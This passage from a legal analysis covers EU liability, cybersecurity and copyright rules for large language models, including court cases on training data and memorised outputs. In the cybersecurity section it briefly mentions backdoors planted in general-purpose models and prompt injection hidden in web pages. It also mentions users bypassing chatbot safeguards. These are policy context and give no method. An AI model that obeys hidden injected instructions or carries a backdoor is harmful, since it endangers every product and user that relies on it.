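Either way, the company holds the evidence the customer needs. Both proposals let a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once she had made her claim plausible. If it refused, the court would presume part of her case, and the company would have to disprove it. Novelli and colleagues described this as a presumed breach of the duty of care under both proposals, which is correct only for the AI Liability Directive. Under the product directive, the court would presume a defect, since the claim does not depend on a duty of care.

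Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, once the customer had established the company's fault, a court could also presume that this fault led to the dangerous answer. Article 4(5) extended the presumption to systems that were not high-risk if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. Novelli and colleagues incorrectly said that the presumption applied only to high-risk systems, which would have excluded most chatbots. They cited Article 4(5) later in their paper, but as a rule on disclosure.

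They wanted to extend disclosure and the presumption to all general-purpose models, with exemptions for lower-risk uses such as video games. They reasoned that all providers, including those of open models, would have "rigorous transparency and recordkeeping obligations" and so would possess the evidence. Their mistake about open models matters here because the Act exempts most providers of those models from the documentation duties. The article says elsewhere that even other providers have no general duty to log what a model does.

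Their proposals on what a company should disclose are more useful. The list includes a report of the incident with the exact time, the conversation logs, evidence that the company followed the relevant standards, and information on how it chose its training data. The customer's lawyer could use these to check what the customer asked and whether the company had tested for dangerous household advice.

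Novelli and colleagues also wanted courts to judge defects and fault partly by how well the company controlled the randomness of the model's output. This is a poor test of safety by itself, because a model with no randomness could give the same dangerous answer every time. They also recommended monitoring the model and measuring how uncertain its answers are, which would help more, though a wrong answer can still have low measured uncertainty.

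The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, as it saw no prospect of agreement, and completed the withdrawal later that year. The EU adopted the other proposal, the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

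Under the final directive, a court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence or the product breaches mandatory safety requirements. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This last rule is the most promising for claims about LLMs. The directive still does not list what a company must disclose, and it limits disclosure to evidence "at its disposal", so it did not close the record-keeping gap that Novelli and colleagues had identified. If the assistant's maker kept no logs, the customer may have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

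Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, a claimant cannot use a breach of them to establish a defect until the rules apply, which for most listed uses means December 2027.

A company may also argue that a wrong answer is information rather than a defective product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice, which was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, did not make a newspaper a defective product. According to the new directive's preamble, information is not a product. But software is one, and an assistant that produces dangerous instructions arguably malfunctions in a way that a newspaper does not. The courts will have to decide whether to treat a wrong answer as information or as a defect in the software.

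The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters most for harms outside the product directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to reputation or discrimination. The product directive does not help a candidate, for example, if a chatbot invents a quotation about them. The AI Liability Directive would have helped with violations of fundamental rights, and it would also have covered claims against people who use AI privately. Such claims now depend largely on national law, without the help with evidence that the proposal offered.

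### Cybersecurity

Novelli and colleagues argued for stronger security rules because the AI Act requires cybersecurity only for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The GDPR requires security for personal data but not for industrial data, which is often what attackers want. Thousands of products may use the same general-purpose model, and a backdoor planted in it may make all of them vulnerable. Novelli and colleagues compared such models to operating systems and argued that fixing a weakness once, in the model, is cheaper than fixing it in every product.

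Novelli and colleagues therefore wanted security duties for all general-purpose models and proposed to bring these models under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU regulation on the security of hardware and software products. The Act sets basic requirements for nearly all products with digital elements, including risk assessments, protection against unauthorised access and security updates. Annex III lists "important" products, such as operating systems, browsers and password managers, which face stricter checks before sale. Novelli and colleagues wanted to add general-purpose AI to that list.

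They said that this would bring the "most stringent" requirements, but by their own account "critical" products, such as smart meter gateways, face a higher level. Even without the proposal, an AI program sold as a product, such as an LLM, will have to meet the basic requirements once they apply, so the proposal is mainly about stricter checks.

Novelli and colleagues wanted security duties for every general-purpose model. The main objection is cost, because small companies would have to pay for assessments that OpenAI or Google could easily afford. Certification also cannot fix weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix reliably, such as a model's susceptibility to malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

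The argument about fixing a weakness once is strongest when customers use a model through the provider's servers, because the correction then reaches everyone immediately. People who have downloaded the weights must install the corrected version themselves. But the Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers products, and covers online services only when they are part of a product. An Annex III listing would therefore fit downloaded models better than models run on the provider's servers, for which a central fix works best.

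Novelli and colleagues also pointed out that the AI Act's risk categories do not predict how easily somebody can attack a system. A system for vocational training may be high-risk because it affects people's careers, yet have few of the technical features that attackers exploit. They wanted safeguards to depend on such features, including the model's complexity. That would be more precise than a duty based on the number of computations, but much harder for an authority to apply.

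The EU has not adopted the main proposal. It passed the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024 without adding general-purpose models to Annex III, although the list includes virtual assistants for smart homes. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but companies have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty for general-purpose models still covers only those with systemic risk. The Commission can add categories to Annex III without a new law, so it could still include general-purpose models.

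For models offered as online services, Novelli and colleagues looked to NIS2, the EU directive on the security of network and information systems. It covers large cloud providers, among others, and requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. NIS2 is a sensible complement to product rules. The EU had adopted it in December 2022, with an October 2024 deadline for member states to write it into national law, but Novelli and colleagues wrote that its formal adoption was "expected soon". CLSR had already published Niels Vandezande's comparison of NIS2 with its predecessor, according to KB's contents list for volume 52. The Commission has since proposed amendments to NIS2 in the wider digital omnibus, which was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

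### Courts, newsrooms and China

Irina Carnat's article in volume 55 is about accountability under the AI Act when courts use generative AI, where the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems both apply. If a company builds a legal research tool for judges on an LLM, the LLM's developer has the duties for general-purpose models. The company is the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists AI that helps judges research or apply the law as high-risk. The court is a deployer and must arrange human oversight. The high-risk duties for the company and the court begin in December 2027.

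Natali Helberger's article in volume 52 is about news organisations, which mostly have lighter duties. A publisher that uses AI to write text on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

Sara Migliorini's article in volume 53 discusses China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China and have no compute threshold. They differ from the EU's rules mainly on content. Chinese providers must uphold "core socialist values" and are responsible, as producers of online content, for what their services generate. Services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The AI Act sets no comparable political standard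 for a model's answers. A provider can release a general-purpose model without the Commission's approval, but must notify the Commission within two weeks if the model meets the Act's compute threshold.

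## Copyright: training data, outputs and payment to authors

The copyright policy and training summary that the AI Act requires refer back to an older law, Directive 2019/790 on copyright. Developers copy works when they train a model, and normally only the rightholder (the author, or a company that has acquired the rights) can permit copying. Articles 3 and 4 of the directive allow it without permission for text and data mining, on different conditions:

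| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose, including profit |
| Lawful access to the work | Required | Required |
| Can the rightholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract exclude the exception? | No | Yes |

A university can therefore mine a photograph for research even if the photographer objects, but a company such as OpenAI cannot mine it after a valid opt-out. Article 4 mentions "machine-readable means" of opting out for works on the open web. The usual method is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Only the website's operator can edit that file, so a photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's site depends on the newspaper to opt out.

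Quintais listed several questions that Article 4 leaves open, including whether an opt-out covers the work itself or only one digital copy, and whether it still counts after the work has been scraped. He thought most public declarations by collecting societies and companies such as Sony Music had no legal effect as opt-outs.

The German case *Kneschke v LAION* was partly about whether ordinary language is enough to opt out. LAION had downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke to check that it matched its caption, for a dataset consisting mainly of links. The website's terms prohibited automated downloading in plain English. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court decided for LAION under Germany's version of Article 3, so the opt-out did not matter, but the court indicated that plain English might suffice. Quintais disagreed, arguing that under the directive's preamble a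 website's terms count as an opt-out only if they are also machine-readable. Novelli and colleagues had earlier argued that developers' software should read the terms.

The Hamburg appeal court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that Article 4 also protected LAION, because software could not reliably interpret an opt-out written as a sentence in website terms in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The ruling supports Quintais on the result but not entirely on the rule, because language models now read website terms easily and the same sentence might be a valid opt-out against a crawler today. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A court in Amsterdam had taken a stricter view of opt-outs than the first Hamburg court. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* says the Hamburg court treated the opt-out as a declaration to people, while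 the Amsterdam court treated it as a signal to machines.

### Whether training is text and data mining

The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns and trends. Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober argue that generative training is not text and data mining, because mining extracts information from works, whereas a generative model also absorbs the authors' expression and uses it to produce new works. Eleonora Rosati takes a middle position, arguing that the exception may not cover every copy a developer makes, such as those made when searching a dataset and retrieving items from it.

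Quintais found Dornis's view hard to reconcile with the legal texts and cited Recital 105 of the AI Act, which describes text and data mining as a technique for developing generative models. A recital from 2024 cannot settle the meaning of a directive from 2019. But Article 53 of the AI Act, which is binding, requires model providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of that directive, and this duty would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training.

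Novelli and colleagues also thought the definition could cover training, but saw practical difficulties. Developers may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires. On a narrow reading, they would have to delete the works after training and could not use them to test the model, so Novelli and colleagues recommended a reading that includes testing. They also said the exception does not cover modifying works to prepare them for training. This is doubtful for computer code, because Article 4 also limits the right to adapt programs.

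Novelli and colleagues based their main objection on the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions. Under this test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. They argued that the exception therefore cannot justify copying that leads to products which replace the originals, as many AI products arguably do. They acknowledged that the test may bind only legislators, in which case a court could not use it against an individual developer.

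The first generative AI case at the Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google*, has produced an answer to this objection, but it is not yet binding. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complained that Google's chatbot Gemini had used its articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his view that the mining exception generally permits training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also concludes that the three-step test does not require a different interpretation.

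But he said developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). He also did not accept the argument that training involves no copying in the legal sense, which Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) had made in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google.

The judges may never answer the question. Szpunar advised them to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) had also urged caution. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

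In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for music, over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that a memorised text is a copy. It also held that the mining exception does not cover this copy, because keeping a whole text goes beyond analysing it. The judgment was open to appeal. It fits Rosati's position better than Dornis and Stober's, since the court accepted that the exception can cover the copying that prepares a work for analysis.

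### The copyright duties in the AI Act

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a provider's copyright policy to aim at complying with EU law, and in particular at identifying and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. Quintais was unsure whether this requires actual compliance, reasonable efforts or merely a document. He thought it required reasonable efforts at most, but that a mere document would be unsatisfactory.

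Article 53(1)(d) requires the training summary to be "sufficiently detailed". Quintais says that listing every work would be impossible because copyright arises without registration and ownership records are poor. The summary can still help a rightholder find out whether the developer copied anything in the EU, whether it had lawful access, and whether an opt-out was in place at the time. In its July 2025 template, the Commission asks providers to name large public datasets and, for most companies, the top 10% of scraped domains by volume of content. An illustrator can learn from this that a developer scraped a website she uses, but not whether it took her drawings.

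A provider that breaches either duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of the money goes to rightholders, and they cannot sue under the AI Act. To get compensation or an injunction, they must prove infringement under copyright law, and a missing summary does not prove it. Quintais thought injunctions might worry AI companies most, because a court could conceivably order a company to withdraw or even destroy a model.

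He nevertheless expected some "regulatory spill-over" between the two laws. He thought a provider that fulfils its duties under the AI Act would probably benefit from a presumption that it had lawful access and respected opt-outs. But a provider that publishes a poor summary may still have obtained every work lawfully.

The presumption in the provider's favour looks too generous. Quintais acknowledges that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these duties, does not check individual works. Its approval of a company's policy would therefore be poor evidence that the company respected a particular illustrator's opt-out. The AI Act's preamble also states that the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright.

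### A model trained outside the EU

Suppose a Californian non-profit scrapes a Danish illustrator's pictures from an American website, despite a valid opt-out under EU standards, and publishes them as a dataset. A company in Texas trains an image model on the dataset and sells the model in Europe. A Berlin firm then builds a greeting-card app on the model.

The non-profit has no duties under the AI Act, because it does not provide a model. EU copyright law does not apply to its copying either, because copyright is territorial and all the copying took place in the United States. The Texan company must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because it sells a general-purpose model in the EU. The Berlin firm provides only a system, so it has neither duty.

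The hard question is whether the Texan company's policy must respect the illustrator's opt-out. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, providers should comply with the copyright duty wherever the training takes place, so that nobody gains an advantage from lower standards abroad. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga defend this with reasoning from product safety. They argue that anyone who sells a product in the EU must meet EU standards, and that the provider can prevent the harm most cheaply. Rosati bases her argument on copyright law instead. She argues that if the copying is essential to a model that people use in the EU, it is part of a process connected to the EU, and EU law can apply to the whole process.

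Quintais rejected both arguments. Recitals are not binding and cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. Copying pictures in Texas and selling a model in Europe are also separate acts, and EU copyright law treats them differently. He found it odd to fine a company for breaching EU copyright law when it had obeyed the copyright law that applied to it. His answer would change if the non-profit had scraped the pictures in the EU, because that copying would come under EU law.

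He argues convincingly that the illustrator could not sue for infringement in Denmark over the American copies merely because the model is on sale there. His argument about the AI Act is weaker than he suggests. Article 53(1)(c) refers to EU copyright law without saying where the training must take place, and the Act expressly applies to providers outside the EU. The recital can be read as explaining that article, in which case the Commission could fine the company even though the illustrator has no claim.

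The Munich judgment could give her another basis for a claim. If the model has memorised one of her pictures and the Berlin firm stores the weights on a German server, there may be an unlawful copy in Germany, wherever the model was trained. She would have to show that the model can reproduce the picture, which is much harder than showing that the picture was in the dataset.

### The code of practice

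Quintais thought the code of practice for general-purpose models, then in its second draft, was a better solution. Companies that signed it would voluntarily accept EU standards, including for work done abroad. They would make reasonable efforts to check whether the compilers of outside datasets had respected opt-outs, and would keep their crawlers away from piracy sites, including those on official watchlists outside the EU.

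The final code, published in July 2025, has five copyright measures. Signatories must:

- adopt a copyright policy;
- crawl only lawfully accessible content, and avoid sites that courts or authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area have recognised as persistent infringers;
- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs;
- take steps against infringing output;
- handle complaints from rightholders.

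The code no longer includes the check on outside datasets. That check would have helped the Danish illustrator, because the Texan company did no scraping itself. The company could sign the code, keep every promise about its own crawler and still train on the non-profit's dataset without asking about opt-outs. The measure on output goes further than Article 53 clearly requires. Quintais thought the copyright policy might have to cover what a model produces, but was not certain.

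### Who answers for the output, and who owns it

Training a model on a work does not make every later output an infringement. Novelli and colleagues said that courts must compare the disputed output with the original work. The output infringes if it closely resembles protected elements of the original or adapts them without permission. Copyright does not protect style alone in most European countries, so a chatbot may write a new story in the style of Dr. Seuss, but not one that repeats pages of *The Cat in the Hat*.

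Szpunar drew a similar line for news in *Like Company*, where the claim rests on press publishers' separate right over online use of their publications. Gemini can look up web articles while composing an answer. In his view, it may report the facts in an article, but the answer could infringe if it recognisably reuses the article's wording or form, so that the user no longer needs to open the original. It also matters whether the chatbot bypassed a paywall. Novelli and colleagues raised a similar concern about AI products replacing the originals, but in relation to training.

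Exceptions for quotation, parody or pastiche may cover some output, though Quintais considered the question under-researched. The Court of Justice has since ruled on pastiche in a music-sampling case. According to IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche* (2026), a use that does not meet the Court's conditions needs a licence.

Novelli and colleagues thought that if an output infringes copyright, the person who wrote the prompt would be liable first, because she directly causes the copy. The developer might also be liable, by analogy with the Court's case law on video platforms. Under those cases, a platform is directly liable if it leaves up uploads it knows are illegal, fails to take reasonable technical measures against infringement, or encourages infringement, for instance through its business model.

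The analogy has found more support than the order of liability. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the song lyrics, not the users, whose simple prompts had contributed very little. Szpunar would make the provider liable if the infringing uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. This is close to the test for platforms. A user is still a more plausible defendant if she deliberately bypasses a chatbot's safeguards to extract a novel.

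Whether someone who writes a prompt is the author of the output depends on how much of it is her own work. Novelli and colleagues distinguish between a model used as a tool for human creativity and one that works largely on its own, and note that intellectual property law centres on human beings. EU copyright protects only an author's own intellectual creation, which must reflect her free and creative choices. Somebody who types "a harbour at dusk" leaves nearly all of those choices to the model. An illustrator who selects one result, redraws the boats and changes the composition has a good claim to copyright in what she contributed.

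### Paying authors

The opt-out lets rightholders charge for training, because developers have to negotiate to use reserved works. OpenAI has signed agreements with publishers including *Le Monde*, the *Financial Times* and Axel Springer. Quintais found no evidence that such deals had raised the pay of individual creators. Authors can license training only if they still own the necessary rights, and many have transferred them to a publisher or producer. The 2019 directive entitles authors to appropriate and proportionate pay when they transfer their rights, but Quintais was unsure how well those rules fit AI training. Mezei and colleagues likewise warned of a licensing economy that solves neither creators' lack of consent nor their lack of income.

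Collective licensing would let a society such as GEMA license many authors' works together. Quintais saw serious obstacles:

- A society can usually license only uses in its own country, so training in Texas would escape it.
- Its contracts with members may not include training rights.
- It would have to keep track of which works its members had opted out.
- It can license non-members' works only under special national rules, which are most common in the Nordic countries.
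- Its repertoire may be so small a part of the training data that collecting the money costs more than it brings in. OpenAI trained even GPT-3 on about 570 gigabytes of filtered text.

The last objection is strong for a chatbot trained on the general web but much weaker for a music generator, because a few collecting societies represent a large share of commercially successful songs. GEMA, one of these societies, has offered AI companies a licence since 2024.

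Quintais also wanted more research on collective bargaining, which American actors' unions have used to negotiate limits on AI. Bargaining can help people who work regularly for a studio or publisher, but it does less for an illustrator whose pictures a developer scraped from the web, because she has no contract with that developer to renegotiate.

Geiger and Iaia proposed replacing the opt-out with a statutory licence. Companies could mine works for commercial AI without permission, but would have to pay authors through collecting societies. A public authority would set the rates or supervise the system. They argued that this would balance two fundamental rights, the freedom of people who create with generative AI and authors' right to benefit from their work.

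Quintais doubted that the EU would repeal an opt-out it had adopted so recently and build new institutions to replace it. The proposal also left unclear whether the model's maker, the provider of the finished system or the compiler of the dataset should pay, and how to divide the money between countries. It would remove the need to find each rightholder before training, which is one of the worst problems of collective licensing. But authors would lose the power to refuse, and a company that trained its model outside the EU might owe nothing.

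The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) describes a Belgian law that gives authors and performers a right to payment from streaming services and content-sharing platforms, even after they have transferred their other rights to a producer. Szpunar accepted this kind of right in principle, provided that rightholders can still permit free use, but objected to some of the detailed rules. His opinion suggests a less drastic option than abolishing the opt-out. A similar right for AI training would address the problem Quintais considered central, that creators have often signed their rights away.

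Martin Senftleben proposed a levy on AI output instead. Providers of systems that can replace human creative work would pay a percentage of their revenue into funds for authors. Quintais objected that this would be a tax rather than a copyright payment, because most output does not use anyone's protected work. He also argued that it would in effect charge for ideas and styles, which copyright leaves free, and that nobody could say how much harm it was compensating. These are good reasons not to call the levy copyright, but as a tax it would have an advantage over the statutory licence, because legislators could base it on sales in the EU wherever the training took place.

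The European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI in March 2026. It wanted EU copyright rules to apply to every generative model on the EU market, wherever the training takes place. Quintais had argued that current law does not have this effect. Parliament also proposed that courts presume a company has used a work if the company does not meet its transparency duties. On payment, it opposed a general licence to train for a flat fee and favoured voluntary collective licences for each sector. Quintais's political doubts about the statutory licence therefore look justified so far, but voluntary licences face the obstacles he described.
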